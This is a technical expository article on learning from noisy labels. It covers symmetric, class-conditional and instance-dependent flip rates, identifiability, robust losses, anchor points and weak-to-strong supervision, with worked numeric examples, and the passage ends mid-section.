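# Symmetric and instance-dependent label noise, and when noisy labels still determine the true labelling

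## What it means for noisy labels to determine the true labelling

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It usually learns from examples labelled by people or other programs, and some of those labels are wrong. These errors are called label noise. Given enough examples, a learner can sometimes still find the correct classification from noisy labels alone. Whether it can depends less on how many labels are wrong than on how the errors are distributed across the inputs.

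Suppose two supervisors label a very large set of short factual statements as true or false. Half of the statements are true, and each supervisor is right 70% of the time. The first knows every answer but carelessly ticks the wrong box with probability 30%, whatever the statement. The second overlooks the word "not", and so mislabels the 30% of statements that contain it and labels all the others correctly.

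Suppose each supervisor labels the statement "Whales are not fish" a thousand times. The careless supervisor labels it "true" about 700 times, so a majority vote gives the correct answer. The supervisor who overlooks "not" labels it "false" every time, and collecting more labels would not correct the error. (Real datasets seldom repeat an input like this, but a learner that pools similar inputs gets much the same effect.) The learner also cannot detect the error from the labels alone, because a flawless supervisor would produce exactly the same labels in a world where every statement containing "not" had the opposite truth value.

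### Flip rates and class probabilities

Some notation makes this precise. The clean label Y of an input x is its correct label, 1 for positive (here "true") and 0 for negative. The noisy label Ỹ is the possibly wrong label that the learner sees. Two flip rates describe the errors at x, one for each clean label:

ρ1(x) = P(Ỹ = 0 | Y = 1, X = x), the probability that a positive turns into a negative,

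ρ0(x) = P(Ỹ = 1 | Y = 0, X = x), the probability that a negative turns into a positive.

The clean class probability η(x) is the probability that the clean label of x is positive, and the noisy class probability η̃(x) is the probability that its noisy label is positive. For a factual statement, η(x) is 0 or 1. It lies between 0 and 1 when the input doesn't contain enough information to determine the label. For example, if ten patients share a list of symptoms and eight of them have influenza, then η = 0.8 for that list, and even the correct labels will differ between patients. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) treats label noise as separate from this overlap between the classes and additional to it.

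An input can receive a positive noisy label in two ways. Either its clean label is positive and survives, which happens with probability (1 − ρ1(x))η(x), or its clean label is negative and flips, which happens with probability ρ0(x)(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ1(x)) η(x) + ρ0(x) (1 − η(x)).

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) builds its analysis on this identity. In the symptom list example, suppose a clinic misses 30% of influenza cases and wrongly diagnoses influenza in 10% of the other patients. If 800 of 1,000 patients with these symptoms have influenza, 560 of them are correctly labelled positive, and 20 of the remaining 200 patients are wrongly labelled positive. The fraction of positive labels is therefore 580/1,000 = 0.58, which matches the formula's result of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.58.

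Anyone who knows both flip rates can run the calculation backwards:

η(x) = (η̃(x) − ρ0(x)) / (1 − ρ1(x) − ρ0(x)),

which here is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. The division fails when ρ1(x) + ρ0(x) = 1. In that case η̃(x) equals ρ0(x) whatever η(x) may be, so the noisy label carries no information about the clean one. The larger practical difficulty is that the learner seldom knows the rates. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, stress that pinning them down from noisy data becomes substantially harder once they vary from input to input.

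The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its most probable clean label, positive where η(x) is above one half and negative where it is below, and no classifier makes fewer errors. The noisy-optimal classifier applies the same rule to η̃(x). A flexible learner reaches it by training on unlimited noisy labels and treating them as correct. The two classifiers are identical for the careless supervisor but disagree on 30% of the statements for the one who overlooks "not".

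When every question has a definite answer, only one of the two flip rates applies at each input. If the statement is true, η(x) = 1 and η̃(x) = 1 − ρ1(x), and if it is false, η(x) = 0 and η̃(x) = ρ0(x). The noisy majority is right wherever the applicable rate is below one half and wrong wherever it is above, and the supervisor's error rate is the average of that rate over all inputs. The careless supervisor has a rate of 0.3 everywhere, while the other has a rate of 1 on 30% of the statements and 0 on the rest. Both average 0.3, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

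A common assumption is also weaker when every input has a definite true label. Menon and colleagues require ρ1(x) + ρ0(x) < 1 at every input, so that each noisy label carries some signal. If a supervisor labels a true statement "false" nine times in ten, ρ1(x) is 0.9. Since the statement is never false, ρ0(x) never comes into play and can be set to zero, which meets the requirement.

### Identifiability, the unmodified learner and sample size

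Noisy labels can "determine" the true labelling in several senses, the most basic of which is identifiability. A learner with infinite data knows the joint distribution of inputs and noisy labels exactly. The Bayes-optimal classifier is identifiable if only one classifier is consistent with this distribution and the assumptions the learner may make about the noise. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, express this as a test of whether every combination of clean labels and flip rates that would produce the observed data has the same Bayes-optimal classifier.

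Without assumptions about the noise, noisy labels never determine the true labelling. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) show this by construction in *Label Noise*. Choose any clean labelling, and imagine a supervisor who ignores it and labels each input x positive with probability η̃(x). The result reproduces the observed data exactly, so every clean labelling fits every set of noisy labels. The supervisor's flip rates are 1 − η̃(x) for clean positives and η̃(x) for clean negatives, which sum to one, the case in which the backward calculation fails. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, bound the error of the best possible learner and also conclude that noisy samples are not enough without clean samples or strong assumptions about the distribution.

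Even the careless supervisor's labels determine the true labelling only under an assumption. If 70% of the labels on the whale statement are "true", they fit a true statement with a 30% flip rate and a false statement with a 70% flip rate equally well. Blanchard and colleagues describe this ambiguity for whole datasets, where swapping the two classes turns any solution into another one unless something limits the total noise. Assuming that the supervisor errs at a single rate below one half rules out the 70% flip rate, so the statement must be true. No assumption this mild makes the labels of the supervisor who overlooks "not" determine the true labelling.

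Identifying the classifier requires less information than identifying η(x). Suppose the flip rate is the same everywhere, unknown but below one half. Then η̃(x) = 0.6 is compatible with η(x) = 1 and a flip rate of 0.4, or with η(x) = 0.6 and no noise. The learner cannot tell which is true, but η(x) is above one half in both cases, which is enough to determine the classifier's label for x.

A separate question is whether an ordinary learner, which trains on the noisy labels as if they were clean, converges to the Bayes-optimal classifier as the data grow without limit. A learner that does is called consistent. Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise when, at every input, the most probable class is the same under the clean and noisy labels. On such a problem the ordinary learner is consistent, provided it is flexible enough to represent the Bayes-optimal classifier.

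The unmodified learner can miss the right classifier even when the noisy data determine it. Suppose the two classes are equally common and a supervisor mislabels 40% of positives, at random, and no negatives. Then 30% of all noisy labels are positive. At an input with η(x) = 0.7, the probability of a positive noisy label is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is below one half, so the unmodified learner wrongly predicts "negative". If the classes are known to be balanced, a learner can instead compare 0.42 with the overall share of 0.30, and it then predicts "positive". Bakshi and Maity prove that a reweighted learner of this kind recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier without being given the flip rates, as long as they sum to less than one. They also prove that when class-dependent flip rates are unknown, the classifier is identifiable only if there are exactly two classes and they are balanced.

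Conversely, if a supervisor's flip rates are irregular but all happen to stay below one half, the unmodified learner converges to the truth on questions with definite answers. But there are no grounds for believing that it has converged to the truth unless higher rates can be ruled out.

Sample size matters only if each input's most likely noisy label is the true one. At 70% accuracy with random errors, about 21 labels of a single input are enough to put the expected majority two standard errors from a tie. At 51% accuracy, about 10,000 are needed. Blanchard and colleagues summarise earlier theory on symmetric noise with non-overlapping classes by saying that training on the noisy data typically suffices and "only the sample complexity changes" (the number of examples a learner needs).

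A lower bound by Zhu and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of difficulty differ. It bounds excess error, the errors a learner makes beyond those of the Bayes-optimal classifier, and has two parts. One shrinks as the sample grows. The other depends on ε, the share of inputs where the noisy labels favour the wrong class or barely favour any class, and with two classes it equals ε/2 regardless of sample size. For the supervisor who overlooks "not", ε is 0.3. The unmodified learner copies all the errors and ends with 30% excess error. No method can guarantee less than 15% across all problems with that much misleading data. A learner would get 15% if it knew which statements were affected and tossed a coin on each of them.

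### Weak supervisors and their students

The supervisor need not be a person. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, train a small language model on correct labels and let it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor. A larger and more capable model, the student, then trains on those labels. The experiment stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A third model, of the student's size but trained on correct labels, serves as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

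PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy).

PGR is 0 when the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 when it does as well as it would have with correct labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) keeps the same set-up and formula. Burns and colleagues turn their language benchmarks into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal classes, so guessing scores about 50%. A near-chance supervisor scores only slightly higher, for example 51%. With that supervisor and a ceiling of 91%, a student that reaches 71% has a PGR of one half.

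A weak model that always gives the same answer to the same input is more like the supervisor who overlooks "not" than the careless one. Its noisy-optimal classifier is the weak model itself, so a perfectly flexible student with unlimited labels would copy every error and score a PGR of 0. A student that does better must be drawing on something besides the labels. Burns and colleagues point to what a large model has already learned in pretraining, which the supervisor may only need to elicit.

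### Three noise models

Theorists classify supervisors by what their flip rates may depend on. Each model in the table includes the ones above it as special cases, and the right-hand column describes a supervisor of each kind who is 70% accurate on the true-or-false task.

| Noise model | Flip rates | Example with 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, or uniform | ρ1(x) = ρ0(x) = ρ, one constant for all inputs | Ticks the wrong box for a random 30% of statements |
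| Class-conditional | ρ1(x) = ρ1 and ρ0(x) = ρ0, one constant for each class | Rejects a random 40% of true statements and accepts a random 20% of false ones |
| Instance-dependent | ρ1(x) and ρ0(x) may vary with the input | Errs on every statement that contains "not" and on no other |

Authors use "instance-dependent" in different ways. Menon and colleagues use it only for noise in which both classes have the same flip rate at each input and that rate is always below one half, which would exclude the supervisor in the bottom row of the table. Zhu and colleagues use it for any flip rates that vary with the input, which is also its meaning in the table. Burns and colleagues also call their weak models' errors "instance-dependent", and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

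## Flips at the same rate everywhere

Symmetric noise, which a careless supervisor produces, is the easiest of the three models for a learner to handle. Zhu and colleagues credit the model to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's 1988 paper *Learning from Noisy Examples*.

When both flip rates equal ρ, the formula for the noisy class probability becomes

η̃(x) = (1 − ρ) η(x) + ρ (1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) η(x).

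Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(η(x) − 1/2).

The difference η(x) − 1/2 is positive where the clean labels favour the positive class and negative where they favour the other. Symmetric noise multiplies this difference by 1 − 2ρ at every x. If ρ is below 1/2, this factor is positive and the sign of the difference stays the same, so the classifier that is optimal for the noisy labels is also Bayes-optimal for the clean ones. At ρ = 1/2 the difference becomes zero everywhere, and above 1/2 its sign reverses.

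Suppose one list of symptoms gives an 80% probability of influenza and another gives 10%. If a clinic gets 30% of its diagnoses wrong at random, the factor is 0.4, so the noisy probabilities are 0.62 and 0.34. If it gets 49% wrong, the factor is 0.02 and the probabilities are 0.506 and 0.492. The signal is then only 2% of its clean size, but the majority label is still right for both lists.

Because the signal is weaker, small errors in fitting the noisy labels become larger errors on clean labels. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρ, and under symmetric noise the two are equal. A classifier that is one percentage point worse than the best possible on noisy labels is therefore 2.5 points worse on clean labels at ρ = 0.3, and 50 points worse at ρ = 0.49. The number of examples a learner needs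 to reach a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)².

The result also depends on treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose a doctor wants to treat anyone whose probability of influenza is above 20%. Menon and colleagues show that a clean threshold t corresponds to a noisy threshold of t + ρ(1 − 2t). With ρ = 0.3, the doctor's noisy threshold is 0.38. A doctor who kept the threshold at 20% would treat patients with a 10% probability of influenza, since their noisy probability is 0.34. The noise leaves only the threshold of one half unchanged, so the learner has to know ρ to use any other.

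### More than two classes

With K classes, symmetric noise means that a share r of labels is wrong and that the errors fall equally on the K − 1 wrong classes. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, work out the noisy probability of each class k. An input keeps a clean label k with probability 1 − r, and any other clean label turns into k with probability r/(K − 1). Hence

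η̃ₖ(x) = r/(K − 1) + (1 − rK/(K − 1)) ηₖ(x).

The first term is the same for every class, so it cannot change their order. The factor in front of ηₖ(x) is positive as long as r is below (K − 1)/K, so the most probable clean class remains the most probable noisy one. This threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

The threshold can be so high because the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. If 85% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, the true class still gets 15% of them, while each wrong class gets about 9.4%. If the errors fell mostly on one wrong class, that class would outnumber the true one at a much lower error rate. Zhu and colleagues prove that an even spread is necessary for the noise to be harmless whatever the clean class probabilities, though the error rate may vary between inputs.

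Zhu and colleagues tested the threshold by flipping training labels at random and measuring accuracy on clean test labels. For two classes, they drew 200 points from each of two overlapping Gaussian clouds and fitted a logistic regression. For ten classes, they trained a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fitted a linear classifier to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The linear classifier used features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

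| Wrong training labels | Gaussian clouds (2 classes) | MNIST (10 classes) | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 40% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 65.1% | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 11.7% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 8.3% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| 85% | 8.5% | 84.9% | 76.9% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 7.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Accuracy falls where the theory predicts. Beyond the threshold, the classifiers do worse than guessing because the true class has become the least common label and they learn not to predict it. With unlimited data, accuracy would drop abruptly at the threshold. With finite data, it starts to fall earlier, as the signal becomes too weak for the sample size. With 45% of labels wrong, accuracy averages 83.3% across the Gaussian runs but ranges from 59.8% to 92.6%.

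The 65.1% at the two-class threshold is almost certainly luck. Labels that flip half the time carry no information, so the expected accuracy is 50%. The 65.1% is also an average of only five runs, and two of the five published rows are identical, which suggests only four distinct runs.

Ordinary deep learning can fall well short of these figures. When Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a much larger network, from scratch on the CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy fell as they added symmetric noise. They attribute this to overfitting, since a large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

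### Learners with a limited choice of classifiers

The derivation assumes a learner that can represent any classifier, but many learners choose from a smaller family, such as linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, sums the results into a score, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero.

A smaller family does no harm by itself, as long as the learner picks the member that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of the clean labels. It disagrees with a noisy label either when it is wrong and the label has not flipped, or when it is right and the label has. The total is

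(1 − ρ)e + ρ(1 − e) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e,

which is smallest for the classifier with the smallest e. Angluin and Laird proved that this strategy works with finite samples. If the flip rate is below one half and there are enough examples, the rule with the fewest disagreements is, with high probability, approximately correct.

But finding that rule can be very hard, because the number of disagreements changes in jumps, so the learner has no slope to follow. Most learners instead minimise a smoother penalty, called a loss, which depends on the score and the label. The usual losses are convex, meaning their graphs never curve downwards, which makes the minimum easy to find.

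Long and Servedio (2008) prove in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* that this substitution can destroy the robustness to symmetric noise. They study boosting, which combines simple classifiers into a weighted vote, and their theorem covers smooth, convex losses that fall towards zero as the score becomes more confidently correct. For every such loss and every flip rate between zero and one half, there are four examples that some linear classifier labels perfectly, but the learner gets two of them wrong, which is no better than random guessing.

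All four examples are positive, and each has two features. One is (1, 0), one is (γ, 5γ), and two are (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number that depends on the loss and the flip rate. A classifier that uses only the first feature labels all four correctly.

The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)) for a positive label and ln(1 + e^s) for a negative one, where s is the score. With γ = 0.01 and a flip rate of 30%, minimising the expected loss gives weights of about 0.87 and 8.94. The scores are 0.87 for (1, 0), 0.46 for (0.01, 0.05), and −0.08 for both copies of (0.01, −0.01), so the learner wrongly labels both copies negative.

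With clean labels, the learner could keep raising the first weight until all four scores were well above zero. When 30% of the labels for (1, 0) are negative, a high score there incurs a large loss on those labels, so the first weight stays near 0.85. The other three examples then score barely above zero, and only the second weight can change their scores much. Increasing it by 1 adds 0.05 to the score of (0.01, 0.05) and subtracts 0.01 from the score of each of the two copies. Raising the second weight keeps reducing the total loss until well after the two copies are misclassified.

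This is consistent with the earlier derivation. A learner that could choose any function would give all four examples a score of about 0.85, which minimizes the expected loss when 30% of labels are wrong, and would classify them all correctly. In the journal version of *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) explain that such a learner can give all errors the same small loss by having equally low confidence everywhere. A linear classifier has to choose between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses.

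Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, therefore attribute the failure to the family of linear classifiers, not to the loss or the algorithm. But changing the loss while keeping the linear family also fixes the problem, so it seems fairer to attribute the failure to the combination of loss and family. The failure also requires unfavourable data. The logistic regression in the Gaussian test uses the same loss and family, yet it reached 91.6% accuracy with 30% of the labels wrong, against 92.1% with none wrong.

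### Losses that sum to a constant

A loss avoids the problem if, at every score, its values for the two labels add up to the same constant C. Menon and colleagues list several such losses. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so C = 1.

If the loss at the clean label is ℓ, the loss at the opposite label must be C − ℓ. The expected loss under symmetric noise is then

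(1 − ρ)ℓ + ρ(C − ℓ) = ρC + (1 − 2ρ)ℓ.

Noise shrinks the differences between the classifiers' losses and adds the same amount to each loss. The order of the losses stays the same, so the classifier with the lowest noisy loss also has the lowest clean loss, however small the family of classifiers is.

For the logistic loss, the two values add up to 1.39 at a score of 0 and to about 10 at a score of 10. Noise therefore adds a penalty for confidence, even when the confidence is justified. This penalty held down the first weight in the four-example problem.

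van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, propose a loss that is both convex and robust. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − s for a positive label and 1 + s for a negative one, which always add up to 2. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to it, because it keeps falling below zero as the score grows instead of levelling off. A convex loss that treats the two labels as mirror images can have a constant sum only if it is a straight line like this one, since any upward curve for one label would require a downward curve for the other.

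Because the loss is a straight line, the learner could lower it forever by making the weights larger, so it needs a limit on their length. With that limit, the best weights for the four examples point in the direction of the examples' sum, (1.03, 0.03), and all four scores are positive. Flipping 30% of the labels multiplies the expected sum by 0.4, which leaves its direction unchanged.

The guarantee is only that noise doesn't change which classifier the loss selects, and that classifier may be poor. If the example at (0.01, 0.05) were at (0.01, 1.2), the sum would be (1.03, 1.18), and the classifier selected by the unhinged loss would mislabel both copies of (0.01, −0.01) even when trained on clean labels.

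van Rooyen and colleagues also show that a strong enough penalty on the squared weights makes most standard learners robust to symmetric noise. The penalty keeps the scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. Long and Servedio, by contrast, prove that neither stopping the training early nor capping the sum of the absolute weights rescues their learners. The two results are compatible, because Long and Servedio fix the cap first and then construct examples that defeat it.

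The idea extends to several classes. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives conditions under which a loss tolerates noise in this setting, and shows that the mean absolute error meets them. If a network gives the labelled class probability p, this loss is 2(1 − p). Its sum over all K possible labels is always 2(K − 1), because the probabilities sum to one. However, *L_DMI* (2019), which proposes another robust loss, cites evidence that the mean absolute error performs poorly with deep networks. This poor performance led researchers to combine it with cross-entropy, the multi-class form of the logistic loss.

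## Flip rates that differ between classes

Many supervisors make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A cautious one may reject a lot of true statements and accept few false ones. Class-conditional noise covers this case, and with constant ρ1 and ρ0 the noisy class probability becomes

η̃(x) = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) η(x).

If the two rates sum to less than 1, η̃ rises in a straight line with η, from ρ0 where η = 0 to 1 − ρ1 where η = 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier switches from "negative" to "positive" at η = 1/2, where

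η̃ = (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2.

This is the right cut-off for noisy labels. It equals 1/2 only if the two rates are equal.

Suppose a supervisor rejects 60% of true statements and accepts 20% of false ones, so that ρ1 = 0.6 and ρ0 = 0.2. True statements are then labelled "true" 40% of the time, and false ones 20% of the time. Since η̃ never exceeds 0.4, an unmodified learner with a cut-off of 1/2 classifies every statement as false. If half the statements are true, its accuracy is 50%, although the labels it trained on were 60% accurate. With a cut-off of 0.3, it would classify every statement correctly.

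When the classes overlap, the unmodified learner can predict the wrong class even if both rates are below 1/2. Its prediction changes where η̃ = 1/2, or equivalently where η = (1/2 − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1). For the earlier clinic, with ρ1 = 0.3 and ρ0 = 0.1, that threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The learner predicts "no influenza" for every list of symptoms that has a 50% to 67% probability of influenza. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* proves that any normally consistent learner becomes inconsistent if such inputs make up a positive share of the data.

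### Using known flip rates

The simplest remedy is to shift the threshold. The learner trains on the noisy labels as usual, estimates η̃, and compares it with (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2 instead of 1/2. This works if the estimates are accurate near the new threshold, which may not be possible with a small family of classifiers.

Loss correction changes the training itself. Natarajan and co-authors introduced it in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013) as the "method of unbiased estimators". Let ℓ1 be a classifier's loss on an input if the label is positive, and ℓ0 its loss if the label is negative. The learner replaces them with

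ℓ̄1 = [(1 − ρ0) ℓ1 − ρ1 ℓ0] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1),

ℓ̄0 = [(1 − ρ1) ℓ0 − ρ0 ℓ1] / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

A clean positive flips with probability ρ1, so its expected corrected loss is (1 − ρ1)ℓ̄1 + ρ1ℓ̄0. When ℓ̄1 and ℓ̄0 are written out in terms of ℓ1 and ℓ0, the ℓ0 terms cancel and leave ℓ1. The same calculation for a clean negative leaves ℓ0, so the expected corrected loss on noisy labels equals the expected ordinary loss on clean ones.

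For the supervisor with rates of 0.6 and 0.2, the zero-one loss turns into these values:

| Prediction | Noisy label "true" | Noisy label "false" |
|---|---|---|
| "true" | −3 | 2 |
| "false" | 4 | −1 |

If a statement is true, the average loss is 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0 for predicting "true" and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1 for predicting "false", the same as the ordinary zero-one losses.

The equality holds for each classifier separately, so it doesn't matter how small the family is. Loss correction therefore also fixes the failure of linear classifiers that Long and Servedio found under symmetric noise. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) also shows how to build, from known rates, a loss whose best classifier on noisy data is also the best on clean data. But correction increases variance. Individual losses now range from −3 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, so the learner needs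 more examples before they average out.

A third method, from Liu and Tao's *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014), weights each training example by the clean probability of its observed label divided by that label's noisy probability. For a true statement in the example, the label "true" gets a weight of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the label "false" gets a weight of 0. The method needs estimates of η̃ as well as the flip rates.

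### What survives without the rates

Because η̃ rises with η, sorting inputs by either one gives the same order. A hospital that wants to test the 100 patients most likely to have influenza can use the noisy ranking without knowing how often its diagnoses are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues show that every cut-off on the clean probability selects the same inputs as some cut-off on the noisy one. The two probabilities therefore give the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags.

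Noisy labels alone don't show where on this curve a classifier lies. Suppose 20% of the patients labelled healthy actually have influenza, and a classifier flags 90% of influenza patients and 5% of healthy ones. Among patients labelled healthy, it flags 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%, so its false-alarm rate looks more than four times as high as it is.

One measure of error avoids this problem. The balanced error is the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes. If a share π1 of the noisy positives are really negative, and a share π0 of the noisy negatives are really positive, then

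noisy balanced error = (π0 + π1)/2 + (1 − π0 − π1) × clean balanced error.

If π0 + π1 is below 1, the same classifier minimises both. Blanchard and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Menon and co-authors with proving that no other measure built from the two error rates has this property for all noise levels and class frequencies. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) shows that a learner can also optimise the area under the ROC curve without estimating the noise. This area is the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative.

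### Anchor points and mutual irreducibility

To place the cut-off, the learner needs more information about the rates. It can get this from anchor points, which are inputs whose clean label is certain. At a certain negative, η̃ = ρ0, and at a certain positive, η̃ = 1 − ρ1. These are the lowest and highest values that η̃ can take, so the learner needn't know which inputs are the anchor points. It can read both rates off the extremes:

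ρ0 = min η̃(x), ρ1 = 1 − max η̃(x).

The right cut-off is then halfway between the extremes. In the example, η̃ runs from 0.2 to 0.4, which gives 0.3.

Scott, Blanchard and Handy introduced a more general condition, mutual irreducibility, in the 2013 conference version of Blanchard and colleagues' paper. It requires that no part of the positive class be distributed exactly like the negatives, and vice versa. Equivalently, η must come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, though it need not reach them.

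Classes can overlap everywhere and still satisfy this condition. Suppose a blood test's readings follow a bell curve for each class, with equal widths and different centres. Almost every patient is positive far enough to one side and negative far enough to the other. If the positive curve is wider, the condition fails, because positives dominate at both ends. With centres 1 apart, standard deviations of 2 for positives and 1 for negatives, and equally common classes, η never falls below about 0.30. A learner that relied on anchor points would infer ρ0 = 0.30 even from flawless labels, set its cut-off at 0.65, and mislabel every input with η between 0.50 and 0.65. With the centres 4 apart, the lowest η is only about 0.03, and the error almost disappears.

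This mistake can't be detected from the noisy data. Blanchard and colleagues prove that any two different noisy class distributions have exactly one explanation that satisfies mutual irreducibility and has π0 + π1 below 1. Of all explanations with that sum below 1, it attributes the most to label noise. They also prove that a decontamination rule must choose this explanation if the rule always gives an answer, treats the classes alike, responds continuously to the noise levels, and recovers the same clean distributions after slight contamination. That makes it a reasonable default, but real classes may overlap too much for it to be correct.

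Their own application was a detector that must tell neutrons from gamma rays by the shape of an electrical pulse. Fission sources emit both, and background radiation adds more, so nobody can collect a pure sample for training. In the raw data, nearly half of the "neutron" examples could be gamma rays. Constant flip rates are plausible because the contamination comes from the source, not the pulse's shape.

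Extremes are also hard to estimate from a finite sample, since a single bad estimate can set the minimum. Mutual irreducibility alone does not guarantee any particular rate of convergence. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* adds two assumptions, that η changes smoothly and that few inputs lie near the boundary. It analyses a method that averages the noisy labels of each input's nearest neighbours, takes the highest and lowest averages as estimates of 1 − ρ1 and ρ0, and uses these to correct for the noise. Up to a logarithmic factor, the method's error shrinks at the best rate possible with clean labels.

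### Known class frequencies, unknown rates

Sometimes a learner knows how common each class is but has no reason to expect anchor points. Let p be the true share of positives and p̃ the share of positive noisy labels, or noisy base rate. Averaging η̃ over all inputs gives

p̃ = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) p.

This is one equation for two unknown rates. Using it to eliminate ρ1 turns the cut-off into

[p̃ + (2p − 1) ρ0] / (2p).

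If p = 1/2, the unknown ρ0 drops out and the cut-off is p̃. The average of η is then 1/2, so the average of η̃ is the value that corresponds to η = 1/2. This is also the case in which the balanced error equals the ordinary error rate.

Bakshi and Maity's reweighted learner applies this cut-off indirectly, by weighting each example by the share of the opposite noisy label. If 30% of the noisy labels are positive, positive labels get a weight of 0.7 and negative ones 0.3. The learner then predicts "positive" where 0.7η̃ exceeds 0.3(1 − η̃), that is, where η̃ exceeds 0.3. In their simulation with two equally common Gaussian classes, this learner did as well as one trained on clean labels once it had 2,500 examples. When only 35% of the inputs were positive, a gap remained even in large samples.

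With unequal classes, two explanations can fit the same data but imply different classifiers. Suppose 20% of a clinic's patients have influenza, 20% of its diagnoses are positive, and η̃ ranges from 0.1 to 0.6. The clinic may have made no mistakes, which puts the cut-off for η̃ at 0.5, or it may miss 40% of influenza cases and wrongly diagnose 10% of other patients, which puts it at 0.35. For a patient with η̃ = 0.4, the clean probability of influenza is 40% under the first explanation and 60% under the second. The two classifiers differ only on inputs with η̃ between 0.35 and 0.5, so they are the same if there are no such inputs.

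For three or more equally common classes, Bakshi and Maity construct the competing explanation by permuting three of them. Suppose a supervisor labels photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits. The labels may all be correct, or every "cat" may be a dog, every "dog" a rabbit and every "rabbit" a cat. Bakshi and Maity require only that the matrix of flip rates have a positive determinant. This rules out swapping the classes when there are two, because the flip rates must then sum to less than 1, but it allows the permutation of three. In practice, most people would rule that out too by assuming that each class's most common label is the correct one.

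That extra assumption defeats the permutation but doesn't rescue the classifier. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of cats as dogs, 20% of dogs as rabbits and 20% of rabbits as cats. A blurry photograph has clean probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.38 for dog and 0.22 for rabbit. Its noisy probabilities are

- cat: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.22 = 0.364
- dog: 0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.384
- rabbit: 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.252

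If these were the clean probabilities, a flawless supervisor would produce the same data, and the best answer would be "dog" instead of "cat". Under both explanations, the classes are equally common and each class's most common label is the correct one. So the conclusion of the published proof for equally common classes holds without the permutation that the proof relies on.

For unequal classes, the proof replaces a small share δ of the supervisor's labels with random ones drawn at the overall noisy frequencies, instead of using a permutation. To keep the noisy data unchanged, the clean probability of each class k has to change from ηₖ(x) to (ηₖ(x) − δpₖ)/(1 − δ), where pₖ is the frequency of the class. The new value is negative if ηₖ(x) is zero, as it is for some class at every anchor point, and Bakshi and Maity don't check for this. If every kind of error has a rate above zero, one can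 repair the proof by reversing the step, that is, by assuming slightly less noise and slightly less certain clean labels. The no-mistakes explanation of the clinic's data is an example of this.

This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the result about anchor points. If the clinic made no mistakes, the clean probability of influenza ranges only from 10% to 60%, so there are no anchor points. Assuming that anchor points exist therefore rules out a clinic without mistakes and leaves flip rates of 0.4 and 0.1. Bakshi and Maity don't assume this, so both explanations remain. With three or more classes, the learner can use anchor points to find the sets of flip rates but not which class each set belongs to, so the learner must also assume that the correct label is the most common one. Other information, such as repeated labels of the same input, can also narrow the possibilities.

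### The same calculation near chance

Suppose a supervisor rejects 88% of true statements and accepts 10% of false ones. If half the statements are true, its accuracy is (0.12 + 0.90)/2 = 51%. The noisy class probability is

η̃(x) = 0.10 + 0.02 η(x).

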